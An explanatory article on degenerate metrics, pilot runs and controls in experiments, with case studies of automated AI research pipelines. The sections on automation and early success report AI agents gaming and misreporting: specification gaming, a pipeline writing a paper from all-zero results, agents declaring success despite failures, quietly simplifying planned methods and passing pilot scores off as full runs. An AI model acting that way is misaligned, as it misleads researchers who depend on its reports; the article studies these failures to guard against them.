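# Degenerate metrics in AI-run experiments: using pilot runs to find outcomes that cannot tell conditions apart

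## What a degenerate metric is, and how it differs from a finding of no effect

A degenerate metric is an outcome measure that cannot distinguish between the things an experiment compares. The clearest sign is that every score is the same. Suppose a researcher wants to know which of four methods trains the best spam filter. She runs each method three times and tests all twelve filters on the same 50 messages. Every filter classifies all 50 correctly, for a score of 1.00. Then she reads the messages and finds that every spam message contains the word "lottery" and no other message does. All four methods pick up on this word, which is enough for a perfect score.

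More runs will not help her, because all four methods score 1.00 every time and their averages will stay tied. Repetition helps when scores vary by chance. If a method scored 0.90 on one run and 0.96 on the next, the average of many runs would settle near its true level, and she could use those averages to rank the methods. The methods may well differ in quality in ways that these 50 messages cannot show but harder ones might.

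Each of the four methods is a condition, one of the settings that an experiment compares. A condition can also be a baseline (the standard method that a new one has to beat) or an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of a method to see what it contributed. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and repeating a condition with new seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. The primary metric is the outcome measure that the conclusion is based on, here the share of messages that a filter classifies correctly. That share is a good metric for spam filters in general and is degenerate only in the experiment as she built it.

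She could have found this out with a pilot run, a small trial that tests the experiment and not the hypothesis. Medical researchers use the term in much the same way. *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) defines a pilot study as a smaller-scale run of all or part of a future study, done to learn whether the study can be done, whether to go ahead with it, and how. It also notes that some researchers use "pilot" to mean a small trial of whether the treatment works. The distinction matters because three seeds are often too few to rank two methods but enough to reveal a metric that never changes.

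### Between-condition and within-condition variance

Two things can make scores differ: the conditions themselves, and chance. Take two conditions, three seeds and a more ordinary set of results.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Condition B | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Write $y_{ij}$ for the score of condition $i$ on seed $j$, with $k$ conditions and $n$ seeds, $\bar y_i$ for the mean of condition $i$ and $\bar y$ for the mean of all the scores. Within-condition variance is how far runs of one condition differ from seed to seed, averaged over the conditions:

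$$s_W^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_{ij}-\bar y_i\right)^2$$

Condition A's scores differ from their mean by −0.02, +0.02 and 0. The squared differences add up to 0.0008, and dividing by $n-1=2$ gives 0.0004. Condition B also gives 0.0004, so $s_W^2 = 0.0004$. Its square root is 0.02, or one message in 50.

Between-condition variance is how far the conditions' true means lie apart. Nobody observes the true means, so the estimate starts from the averages:

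$$s_M^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\bar y_i-\bar y\right)^2$$

The averages 0.72 and 0.78 each lie 0.03 from the overall mean of 0.75, so $s_M^2 = 0.0009 + 0.0009 = 0.0018$. This figure is slightly too large. An average over three seeds still carries some luck, and two conditions with the same true mean would rarely have exactly the same average. If the runs are independent, luck contributes about $s_W^2/n$, and subtracting it gives the estimate:

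$$s_B^2 = s_M^2 - \frac{s_W^2}{n} = 0.0018 - \frac{0.0004}{3} \approx 0.0017$$

In this table, the variance between conditions is about four times the variance due to chance. For the spam filters, both variances are zero. In the formula, adding seeds shrinks $s_W^2/n$, the error in the averages, but does not change the distance between the true means. If that distance is zero, there is no true difference to detect, however many seeds are run.

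Researchers who don't measure how much scores vary within a condition can mistake chance for an effect. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes this problem in its own project. The team had been comparing training recipes by single scores, assuming without testing that running one recipe twice would give the same score. They then reran a recipe, changing only the seed, which in their set-up sets the starting values of some added weights and the order of the training examples. The resulting spread showed how much scores vary when the recipe stays the same. They compare this to measuring one object twice, to learn a ruler's precision, before claiming that two objects differ in length.

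Random variation can also come from several sources. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two neural-network architectures on small simulated maps, separates it into differences between training seeds, differences in how well a given seed performs on a given map, and noise from running the same trained network on the same map again. Combining these is fine for a first look, but which one is largest matters when deciding what to repeat.

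A metric can be nearly degenerate even when every score is different. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) applies a similar split to benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into separate features. It trained four variants of the tool from three seeds each and scored each run at nine points in training, which gives 108 scores per metric. On two of the 34 metrics, differences between the variants made up only 9 and 10 per cent of the variance, and most of the rest was noise from the seed and the point in training. Those percentages may even overstate the real differences, because averages over three seeds still contain noise. Running more seeds could show whether the variants really differ on these metrics, whereas no number of seeds could do that for the spam filters.

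### Three patterns that look alike

Suspiciously regular results come in three patterns, two of which are faults. The table gives an invented example of each, again with 50 test messages.

| Pattern | Condition A, three seeds | Condition B, three seeds | Variance of the condition averages ($s_M^2$) | Within-condition variance ($s_W^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value identical | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
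| Values vary by seed but match across conditions | 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.74, 0.72 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Values identical across seeds but different between conditions | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 | 0.78, 0.78, 0.78 | 0.0018 | 0 |

When every value is identical, the researcher learns nothing about how the conditions compare. The cause may be a task that is too easy or too hard, or a bug that runs the same code for every condition.

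Scores that match seed by seed are easier to miss because they still vary from one seed to the next. They have a nonzero standard deviation, and they pass a check that pools all six numbers and tests whether they vary. Comparing the conditions within each seed reveals the problem. Careful experimenters often give every condition the same seeds, as *Memory or a Clock?* does with 30, so that shared luck cancels when they subtract one score from the other. In the table, those differences are 0, 0 and 0. Two methods that work differently might get identical scores once or twice on a coarse scale of 50 messages, but they would seldom do so on every seed. The estimate of between-condition variance is negative (0 − 0.00013) because the averages are closer together than independent luck would put them. The most likely explanation is that the seed reaches the code but the setting that names the condition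 does not.

Scores that repeat across seeds but differ between conditions come from a deterministic experiment, one without chance variation. Researchers sometimes aim for this. The protocol in *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) fixes the seeds in each software library and uses GPU routines that return the same output for the same input, so chance enters only when the researchers draw random subsets of the data or resample it to compute confidence intervals. An experiment with neither step would give the same score every time but could still be informative, so a pilot that rejected every experiment with zero within-condition variance would discard sound work. In the table, condition B classifies 39 messages correctly and condition A 36, and a rerun would give the same result. To find out whether the gap of three would hold up on other messages, researchers would need to test new messages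 rather than run more seeds.

### When "no difference" is a finding

A finding that the choice of method makes no difference can be true and worth knowing, but equal scores support it only if the experiment would have shown a difference had there been one. The spam researcher's experiment would not have, so her equal scores don't support that finding.

Clinical researchers call this property assay sensitivity, meaning a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines the term. It is the American edition of a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation completed in 2000 for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The European Medicines Agency still lists that guideline as the version in effect in *ICH E10 Choice of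 control group in clinical trials*.

Under the guideline's reasoning, a trial that finds one treatment better than another has shown that it can detect a difference. If a trial finds no difference, either the treatment does not work or the trial, as designed and conducted, could not have shown that it does. The FDA guideline mentions that a trial can lose sensitivity when patients tend to get better on their own, because the drug then has no room to improve them further. This is the clinical counterpart of a filter at 1.00. Even in well-controlled studies, effective drugs for depression, anxiety and angina, among other conditions, regularly fail to beat a placebo.

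An insensitive experiment does more harm when its designer hopes to find no difference. Drug companies run non-inferiority trials to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin, but the two drugs will also look alike if neither worked in the trial. According to the guideline, such a trial can lead to an erroneous conclusion of efficacy. Machine-learning research uses similar designs, such as ablations used to conclude that a component is dispensable and comparisons used to conclude that a cheap method is as good as an expensive one. A degenerate metric wastes the budget of an experiment meant to show an improvement, but in these designs it produces the result the researcher wanted.

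Statistical methods can solve part of this problem. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists, and the journal rules in PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* list confusing the two among the top reasons for rejecting a study plan before review. PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, written for a platform that reviews study plans before the research begins, recommends equivalence testing or Bayesian analysis to authors who want to show that conditions do not differ. In an equivalence test, the researcher names in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then shows that the data rule out anything that large. This guards against concluding that conditions are the same when the experiment was just too noisy. It doesn't help with the spam filters, because their differences are exactly zero on every seed and would fall below any threshold the researcher chose.

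The spam experiment lacks a positive control, which is a condition known to change the outcome. Researchers include one to show that the metric can register a change. In medicine, the positive control is often an established drug, tested alongside the new drug and a placebo in a three-arm trial. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the failure can be attributed to the new drug rather than to the trial. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has shown little about either drug. PCI Registered Reports asks authors to specify such checks before they know the results and to keep them independent of the main hypothesis. Its model example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to search for signs of life on Earth, where life was already known to exist.

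The control's effect has to be about as subtle as the one being studied. The spam researcher could add a filter trained on randomly shuffled labels, and its score would probably drop sharply, but that would show only that the metric can tell a working filter from a broken one. A filter trained on a tenth of the data would be a better control. It should be somewhat worse, yet here it would very likely score 1.00 too, which would show that the metric misses smaller differences. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system that searches DNA and RNA sequences for biological hypotheses, uses a similar control. It simulates labels that depend on five chosen features, then reruns the analysis to see whether those five come out on top. An empty result on the real data counts as informative only if the analysis recovers a planted effect of comparable size.

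Positive controls can fail too. One experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used a control that removes from a language model the direction most closely tied to a concept. Removal should hurt the model's predictions of that concept more than its other predictions. At one layer of a small model, it did so for all 110 features, and the test under evaluation detected every one. At one layer of a larger model, it had the opposite effect for 93 per cent of features, and the test detected 7 per cent. Without a separate check that the removal had worked, the test would have seemed to be at fault for the low detection rate. The researchers kept the control only where the opposite effect appeared in fewer than one case in ten.

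### Why automation raises the stakes

An automated research pipeline is software in which AI models plan, code, run and write up experiments with little or no human input. It may write up a column of twelve perfect scores that a person would usually stop to question. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, warns that machines able to do science could also "automate error". Ordinary software checks do not catch a degenerate metric, because the code runs to the end and the log holds real numbers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, describe a case in which eight strategies all scored zero and the paper still passed the pipeline's test for fabricated figures, although the pipeline also includes a pilot check for identical scores.

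Other studies of AI agents suggest that execution is often the lesser problem. Across the 280 autonomous research runs in *ResearchClawBench* (2026), failures were concentrated in unsuitable experimental designs and mismatched evidence, and crashes made up a smaller part. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, and their most common process failure, in 63 of 400 cases, was reimplementing a method without ever checking the result. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes false signals of success, including a simulation that exited normally after a fatal input error, and adopts the rule of judging success by what a run produced. That rule would catch the failed simulation, but it would catch the spam experiment only if somebody also compared the numbers across conditions.

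Running the agent again does not always guard against this either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines programming tasks on which an agent made five attempts and submitted a wrong solution each time. The five solutions to a task were far more alike than solutions to unrelated tasks, so the agent was making much the same mistake each time.

A pipeline can also pass a check on its metric while leaving the experiment as uninformative as before. This is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead.

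## What automated research pipelines do with pilot runs

AutoResearchClaw, the pipeline that Liu and colleagues released in May 2026, includes an explicit check for degenerate metrics. It takes a research idea through 23 stages, from the literature search to the formatted paper. In its developers' own comparison on 25 machine-learning topics, it scored higher overall than two rival pipelines. Running unaided, it scored 0.94 out of 1 for writing the code, but only 0.56 for getting valid output from that code and 0.44 for analysing the results.

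### A pilot inside the generated code

The check is part of the instructions for the stage that writes the experiment's code. They require a pilot run of two conditions, with three to five seeds each, to confirm that the primary metric varies across conditions. If every condition scores the same, the program prints a warning of degenerate metrics and, before the full run, makes the task harder or easier to move scores off the top or bottom of the scale.

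In the spam experiment, this pilot would train two of the four methods three times each, and all six scores would be 1.00. A sensible adjustment would be to add test messages in which the word "lottery" does not reveal whether the message is spam. Liu and colleagues do not specify which adjustments the program should make, and they describe no second pilot to check whether an adjustment worked, so the full run would start even if every filter still scored 1.00.

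The pipeline enforces four requirements "at prompt level", including the pilot, which means that a prompt tells a language model to include the pilot in the program it writes. The pilot exists only if the model complies and works only if the model writes it correctly. Some other parts of the pipeline do not depend on the model in this way. For instance, the generated code has to report its scores through a read-only module, so it cannot redefine how the pipeline records them. Liu and colleagues describe no equivalent for the pilot, so the same model writes the experiment, the test of the experiment and the remedy. If the model misunderstands the metric, it may repeat the mistake in all three.

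The same prompt also requires the full run to cover every condition once before starting any parameter sweep, a series of runs that tries many values of a setting. The experiment has a time limit, by default five to ten minutes, so the order determines which results the researcher has if time runs out. Suppose an experiment has four methods with three seeds each, and time runs out after five runs. A program that finished one method before starting the next would have three scores for the first method, two for the second and none for the others. Running each method once first would give a score for all four, plus a second score for one of them. This order also produces scores for every condition early on, whereas the pilot covers only two. Comparing those first scores would be a quick second test for a degenerate metric, but the requirement does not include this comparison.

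A separate static check inspects the program before any of it runs, looking for faults such as ablations with identical implementations and metric values typed directly into the code. For example, an ablation that should omit a method's step for removing duplicate messages might contain exactly the same code as the full method. The two would then score the same on every seed, and comparing their code can reveal this with almost no computation. The comparison could not reveal the fault in the spam experiment, where the four methods have different code but the same score.

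### What happens after the results come in

Once the experiment has run, three AI agents debate the results: an optimist, a sceptic who questions the statistics, and a methodologist who checks for leaks between training and test data. The pipeline then does one of three things. If the evidence supports the hypothesis, it proceeds to the paper. If the results are weak but the direction is sound, it refines the experiment and runs it again. If the approach is fundamentally flawed, it pivots, returning to the hypothesis stage with the failure on record. None of these cases quite fits a sound experiment that refutes its hypothesis. Liu and colleagues list degenerate results, alongside outright failures, as a trigger for automatic repair.

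The pipeline allows at most ten refinements and two pivots. The published pseudocode increases each counter at the end of a round, so the caps allow ten rounds of running and analysis for each research direction, and two directions in all. When the pipeline reaches these caps, it starts drafting the paper, even if its last decision was to refine or pivot. The pseudocode has no branch for giving up on the question.

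A failure in one run can also affect later ones. AutoResearchClaw stores lessons from repairs, from its decisions to refine or pivot, from human comments and from its verification steps, and it adds the relevant ones to later prompts. Each lesson has a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, and its weight halves every 30 days:

$$w = s \cdot 2^{-\Delta t/30}$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the lesson's age in days. A lesson with a severity of 0.8 has a weight of 0.4 after one month and 0.2 after two. Liu and colleagues do not list warnings among the sources of these lessons, so a degenerate metric that triggered a warning but no repair might leave no lesson for the next run.

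### Eight strategies with zero bias

The eight zero scores mentioned earlier come from the benchmark's tenth topic, T10, which compares cross-validation strategies on small samples. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into k parts and holds out each part in turn. In the leave-one-out version, each part is a single example. One of T10's outcomes is estimation bias, the average gap between the estimate and the model's real performance.

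In the fully automatic run, every strategy had a reported bias of exactly zero, with zero variance. This is hardly credible. Five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 80 per cent of the data and leave-one-out trains it on all but one example, so their estimates should differ at least slightly. With so little data, the estimates should also change from seed to seed. Zero is the best possible bias, so any single row of the results would have looked like a perfect score. Liu and colleagues do not explain where the zeros came from. A program would produce them if it subtracted each estimate from itself or never filled in its results.

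The pipeline's ablation checker flagged pairs of conditions as identical, and a zero-variance warning appeared, but the run continued and produced a complete paper. The pipeline's own quality stage scored the paper 4.0 out of 10, below the benchmark's acceptance mark of 5. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the warning came from the pilot or a later check, or whether the program tried adjusting the difficulty.

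The paper passed the pipeline's check for invented numbers because the zeros were real. During a run, the pipeline records every value the experiment produces, including the mean, standard deviation and individual seed scores for each condition. After the paper is drafted, a program looks up each of its numbers in that record, and the pipeline rejects the paper if a number in the abstract, experiments section or results section has no match. The program checks each claim only against the entries for the relevant condition, so that a score from one method cannot support a claim about another. It never compares the conditions with each other. In T10, all eight rows were identical, so even a number copied from the wrong row would have matched.

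This check is still worth having, although it was designed to catch a different fault. When Liu and colleagues removed it, the number of acceptable papers on ten topics rose from three to five, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

This pipeline stops experiments that crash more readily than experiments that return zeros. The drafting stage does not write a paper if it finds no usable metric. In a study of ten topics under seven levels of human involvement, 13 of the 70 runs were invalid, and 11 of those ended at this stage, for reasons such as missing software packages or a dataset that would not load. The T10 run had 51 entries in its results file, so it passed this check.

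Liu and colleagues compare this run with a guided one on the same topic, in what they call CoPilot mode. At several stages, people told the pipeline to check that the strategies produced different outcomes, that leave-one-out fitted the time budget, and that the paper claimed nothing beyond the logs. In the debate over hypotheses, a contrarian agent questioned whether the design could detect meaningful differences, and the pipeline narrowed its hypotheses in response. The experiment then logged nonzero contrasts across nine model-selection procedures, and the paper scored 8.0, though the study was still exploratory. The ablation checker raised warnings again, but this time the paper reported them as limitations.

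### How much the T10 case supports

The pipeline detected the fault and wrote the paper anyway, so a warning may not be enough. The case provides much less evidence about what would have been enough, because it covers one topic, with one run in each mode.

The human comments came from a script, not from a person watching the run. They asked the pipeline to verify that the contrasts were nonzero, and zero contrasts were the fault that had spoiled the automatic run. A researcher with no reason to suspect identical outcomes might not have asked for this check. Passing it would also not show that the contrasts were correct, since they can be nonzero and still be wrong.

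The guided run received comments on the literature, the hypotheses, the design, the writing and the final review, so the question about contrasts may account for only part of the rise from 4.0 to 8.0. Results from all ten topics give some idea of how much each stage contributed.

| Mode | Stages with human comments | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
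| Full-Auto | None | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25% |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, design | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, quality review | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50% |
| CoPilot | All six of these | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |

Comments made before the experiment raised the mean score by only a quarter of a point, which suggests that most of the benefit did not come from avoiding uninformative designs. Liu and colleagues argue that early and late comments solve different problems. Early comments make the design workable but do not prevent overclaiming in the paper, and late comments cannot supply evidence that the experiment never produced. The table fits this explanation, although the numbers are small. When the researchers ran the automatic mode three times per topic and kept the best result, its mean score was 5.62 rather than 4.03, so chance alone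 can move these scores by more than a point.

No reported experiment measures the effect of the pilot run alone. Liu and colleagues removed the debates, the automatic repair, the stored lessons and the check for invented numbers, one at a time, and also removed the debates and the repair together. Removing the debates lowered mean quality the most, from 5.62 to 4.25, and removing the repair lowered the number of completed topics the most, from ten to six. They did not test the system without the pilot run, and they do not report how often it finds identical scores or how often an adjustment then makes the experiment usable.

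### Pilots that look for other faults

A pipeline can run a pilot without testing for a degenerate metric. For example, it might run an experiment in stages of growing size (a mini-pilot on a handful of cases, a pilot, then the full version) and move to the next stage whenever the code appears to be correct. This is a good way to find bugs with little compute, but the spam experiment would pass every stage because its code is correct.

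A pilot can also fail because its measurements vary too much. *AutoResearch* (2026), from EvoMap's Infinite Evolution Lab, describes a pipeline separate from the similarly named AutoResearchClaw. One of its tasks was to measure how fast a computer could multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices. The plan required the calculation to finish within 200 milliseconds and match two reference results to within a relative error of $10^{-5}$. The timings also had to be stable, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 20 per cent over ten trials.

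The pilot was fast and accurate enough, but its timings were too unstable, so the pipeline rejected the result and looked for the cause. The program had confused elapsed time with processor time, which is added up across all cores. A calculation that keeps eight cores busy for 3.4 milliseconds uses about 27 milliseconds of processor time, so a measurement that mixes the two can vary even when the calculation is steady. After correcting the error and rerunning the experiment, the pipeline measured a stable 3.4 milliseconds.

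This pipeline blocks any result that fails a criterion. A separate agent judges the important outcomes. It sees the hypothesis, plan, output and criteria, but not the reasoning of the agent that did the work. Unless the verdict is a pass, the experiment goes back for diagnosis, revision or a rerun. The pipeline can also stop before it reaches its target. On a task of classifying tweets about disasters, it raised its score from 0.763 to 0.805, then stopped short of its target of 0.835 because the latest changes were adding little, and kept the negative result.

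A stability criterion, however, would not have caught the spam researcher's problem. Twelve scores of 1.00 have a standard deviation of zero, so their coefficient of variation is 0 per cent, the best possible value. For the zeros in T10, the coefficient is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so the outcome would depend on how the program handled the error. AutoResearchClaw's rule, by contrast, would probably have missed the faulty timings, because unstable measurements of two conditions almost never agree exactly. A pilot therefore needs both tests to catch both faults.

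EvoMap's researchers also audited five pipelines' records from the matrix task. They confirmed four problems for their own pipeline, seven for AutoResearchClaw and between five and eight for each of the other three. These counts are weak evidence about the value of a pilot because they cover problems of every kind and come from the developers of one of the pipelines.

### Criteria set before the run

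The matrix experiment had its criteria before it had any results. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, build a whole pipeline around this practice. DAGLoop improves a machine-learning method by testing its components individually, or in groups where several have to work together. For each test, it records in advance the effect it expects, the conditions that the effect requires, the quantity to measure and the criterion for success. Then it runs the method without the component and with it. If higher scores are better, and $m^-$ and $m^+$ are the scores without and with the component, a test of performance can pass only if

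$$m^+ - m^- > \max(0, \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold from the plan. The result must also meet any further numerical criterion that the plan contains.

Under this rule, a component cannot pass on identical scores, because the difference must be greater than zero. But DAGLoop checks the validity of a run separately from the size of the effect, and two spam filters that both score 1.00 would count as valid runs, with finite scores and matching reports. The pipeline would record a valid test in which the component had no effect, and would then revise the component or the expectation behind it, even though the metric was degenerate. The advance plan would make this mistake look more rigorous.

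DAGLoop deals with one common source of false nulls, which arises when one component of a method builds a new representation of the data and a second component uses it. Adding the first alone may leave the final score unchanged, and testing the second without the first would be meaningless. The pipeline therefore tests the first component on an intermediate property, then keeps it in both versions when it tests the second. On a task of joining two database tables, it first confirmed that a new lookup structure passed all its checks. The task still took 74.8 seconds with that structure in place, but adding a new search procedure that used it cut the time to 0.04 seconds. A pipeline that judged the lookup structure by speed alone might have discarded it.

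When Wang and colleagues removed these small tests and had the pipeline evaluate only complete methods, the mean score on six tasks, with two runs each, fell from 0.537 to 0.491. The full version did better on every task. This suggests that small planned experiments help a pipeline find better methods, but the comparison was not designed to test whether they prevent degenerate metrics.

In the same study, DAGLoop and a rival agent tied at exactly 1.0000 on 5 of the 36 tasks in the main comparison. The benchmark converts raw results, such as running times, into scores with an upper limit, and Wang and colleagues note that programs with different raw results can therefore tie. The score was degenerate for those two agents on those five tasks, though the raw results might still have separated them. DAGLoop uses the raw measure to test its components.

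Running a single condition can reveal a ceiling like this before any comparison. *craft-autoresearch*, a set of instructions for AI agents published by the developer sungjunlee, requires this check when agents improve prompts and similar instruction files. The agent runs the current version on three to five test inputs and scores the outputs, mostly with yes-or-no tests. If this baseline passes 95 per cent or more of the tests, the agent must not start making changes. According to the instructions, such tests measure only form, such as headings or length, and miss quality. The agent must instead read three to five real outputs, identify qualities the tests missed, add two or three new tests and take a new baseline.

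This rule would have stopped the spam experiment after the first method. The instructions also include a safeguard that needs no runs. For every test of content, the agent has to name an output that the current version could plausibly produce and that would fail the test. If it cannot think of one, the test is probably too easy. If the spam researcher had looked for a message in her test set that a reasonable filter would misclassify, she would have found the problem with the word "lottery".

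The 95 per cent rule has limits. It covers only the top of the scale, so an agent whose baseline passed no tests could start work even if every later version was also bound to score zero. It is coarse when there are few tests. With 12 results, 11 passes make 92 per cent, so only a perfect baseline would trigger the rule. It also suits attempts at improvement better than ablations. A method that scores 100 per cent has no room to improve, but removing one of its components may well lower the score, which would be informative. The instructions include a worked example of the procedure but no data on how often the rule prevents a wasted experiment.

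### When the agent declares success too early

Any of these rules can fail if the agent in charge treats a bad result as a good one. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with six AI agents and little human help. Three attempts failed, one during the experiment and two during evaluation of the results. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The agents used 2025 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

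One of the six recurring problems they list is "overexcitement that declares success despite obvious failures". They don't give it as a main cause for any single attempt. All three failures involved what they call implementation drift, in which the agent gradually replaces the planned method with a simpler one. Still, an agent that tends to call broken runs successes is a poor judge of whether a warning sign in a pilot run matters. The same tendency appeared in the writing, and a human and the coding agent edited the text together to tone down overoptimistic claims about the results.

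Their pipeline had an agent for failed experiments that could revise the idea or the hypotheses, or ask another model for advice. It seldom ran because the humans ended most failed experiments themselves. The four attempts therefore provide little evidence of what the pipeline would have done with a failed pilot on its own.

A pilot run is quick and already works, so an agent that has trouble with the full experiment may report the pilot's scores instead. When a task was long or complicated, the coding agent sometimes ran the experiment in a "sample" or "test" mode, and later stages failed as a result. In one attempt, training had completed 1 per cent of its steps when the agent ran into time limits and rewrote the program around a simpler method. AutoResearchClaw's check for invented numbers might not catch a pilot reported as the full experiment, since a pilot's scores are real measurements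 too. To prevent this substitution, a pipeline has to label pilot runs as pilots and keep their scores out of the final results.

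## Choosing the pilot's conditions, seeds and test cases

AutoResearchClaw's pilot uses two conditions and three to five seeds, but Liu and colleagues do not say which two. A sensible pair is the baseline and the condition the researcher expects to differ from it most. If those two tie, conditions that differ less will probably tie too.

An experiment with eight conditions has 28 possible pairs, and a two-condition pilot examines only one of them. One pair would have been enough for the eight cross-validation strategies that all scored zero, because any two of them would have shown the fault. But it would rarely be enough when a fault is confined to two conditions, such as when two ablations run the same code. A pair picked at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of being the faulty one, and a pair picked to be as different as possible would almost certainly miss it.

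The alternative is to run every condition once, which takes 8 runs and lets you compare all 28 pairs. If the seed fixes all of a run's random choices, two conditions that run the same code will get exactly the same score.

| Pilot | Runs | Pairs compared | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline and most different condition, three seeds | 6 | 1 of 28 | A metric stuck at one value for every condition | Duplicates among the other conditions |
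| The same two and a positive control, three seeds | 9 | 1 of 28, plus the control | Whether the metric registers a known change | Duplicates among the other conditions |
| All eight conditions, one seed | 8 | 28 of 28 | Any exact duplicate | How much scores vary by chance |

Different methods can also tie by coincidence. If the methods are about equally good, at least one tie is likely among 28 pairs scored on 50 messages. Comparing the individual answers helps to tell a coincidence from a duplicate. There are 230,300 ways to choose four messages out of 50, so two different filters that each misclassify four would seldom pick the same ones unless those messages were unusually hard.

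Duplicate conditions can also get different scores when the seed does not control everything, as is common in experiments that call a language model over the internet. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared ways of running an AI code reviewer on eight pieces of code with planted defects, three times each. Two of the versions differed only in their second pass. Their 48 stored first-pass prompts matched byte for byte between the two versions, yet the first passes found the defect in 15 of 24 runs for one version and 20 of 24 for the other. Someone who saw only those scores could have mistaken the first passes for two different methods. Comparing the prompts revealed the match without further runs, although Kwon did not verify that the model version and settings were also the same.

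### Adding a positive control

A positive control adds three runs to the pilot and helps tell a degenerate metric from a real tie. Kwon used one to test the program that judged the reviewers' claims, mixing in fabricated claims about as difficult as the real ones. The program rejected all 12 fabricated claims, kept 11 of the 12 real ones and wrongly rejected none.

Negative controls make results easier to interpret. *A budget-dependent crossover between coverage- and response-based training-set selection* (2026) tests a learned way of choosing training data for models of atomic forces, using AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers planted a known signal in generated data, the learned method beat the baseline by 0.315. Its advantage was 0.004 when they shuffled the signal and 0.026 when there was no signal, so the method was responding to the signal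 and not just to an extra column of data.

A pilot can also reveal that the control itself is badly built. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) built control classifiers to respond to a known visual feature, then checked whether its audit identified that feature. Each control had to pass in at least three of four settings. The control for a bluish-white veil over the skin failed in all four. Changing the blood vessels moved its output by 4.9 units, as did changing the pigment, but changing the veil moved it by only 1.2. The team traced the failure to the control's design and built new controls from pairs of training images that differed in the target feature but were closely matched on the six others. All the new controls passed in at least three settings.

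Some controls cost almost nothing. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, had AI models write tests for existing programs, then planted small defects in the programs and counted how many the tests caught. Two faults in the set-up spoiled several paid runs. A crash looked like a score of zero, and newly written tests were silently left out of the count. Otterson added a probe that plants a test and confirms that the set-up detects it, without calling a model.

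### False alarms and misses in small pilots

A small pilot can make a sound experiment look degenerate. Suppose each run simply succeeds or fails, and the true success rates are 95 per cent for condition A and 80 per cent for condition B. If the runs are independent, the chance that all six runs of a three-seed pilot succeed is

$$0.95^3 \times 0.80^3 = 0.857 \times 0.512 \approx 0.44$$

The researcher would see six identical scores 44 per cent of the time, even though the conditions differ by 15 percentage points. With five seeds, the chance that all ten runs succeed is

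$$0.95^5 \times 0.80^5 = 0.774 \times 0.328 \approx 0.25$$

With $n$ seeds per condition, the probability of a false alarm is $0.76^n$, since 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. It first drops below 5 per cent at 11 seeds per condition, or 22 runs in total. Comparing averages produces slightly more false alarms, because the conditions also tie when each fails the same number of times. With three seeds per condition, the averages are equal 49 per cent of the time.

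Most metrics average over many test cases, so each seed produces many answers. The table assumes three seeds per condition and independent answers, so a condition tested on 50 cases has 150 independent answers.

| True success rates | Error | One outcome per run | 50 test cases per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 80% | Equal averages make a sound experiment look degenerate | 49% | 0.001% |
| 90% and 90% | Unequal averages make equal conditions look different | 41% | 92% |

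With 150 answers per condition, an exact tie is so unlikely that false alarms almost disappear. However, a rule that passes any nonzero difference will usually pass two equally good conditions as well, because they nearly always differ by an answer or two unless the runs are exact copies. A pilot with many test cases therefore needs a threshold for how large the difference must be.

The number of test cases can also be misleading. The spam researcher's 50 messages tested only one very easy distinction. In Kwon's study, eight cases and four versions of the reviewer made 32 combinations, each run three times, but the extra runs largely repeated the first. In 21 of the 32 combinations, the reviewer found the defect all three times or missed it all three times. About 14 would have come out that way if the runs had been independent, with the success rates Kwon reports for each version.

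Two of Kwon's comparisons had p-values of 0.017 and 0.019 when all 24 runs of a version were treated as independent. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there is no true difference.) When Kwon treated the eight cases as the independent units, the values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. Kwon concludes that the remedy is to use 12 to 25 cases rather than more repeats.

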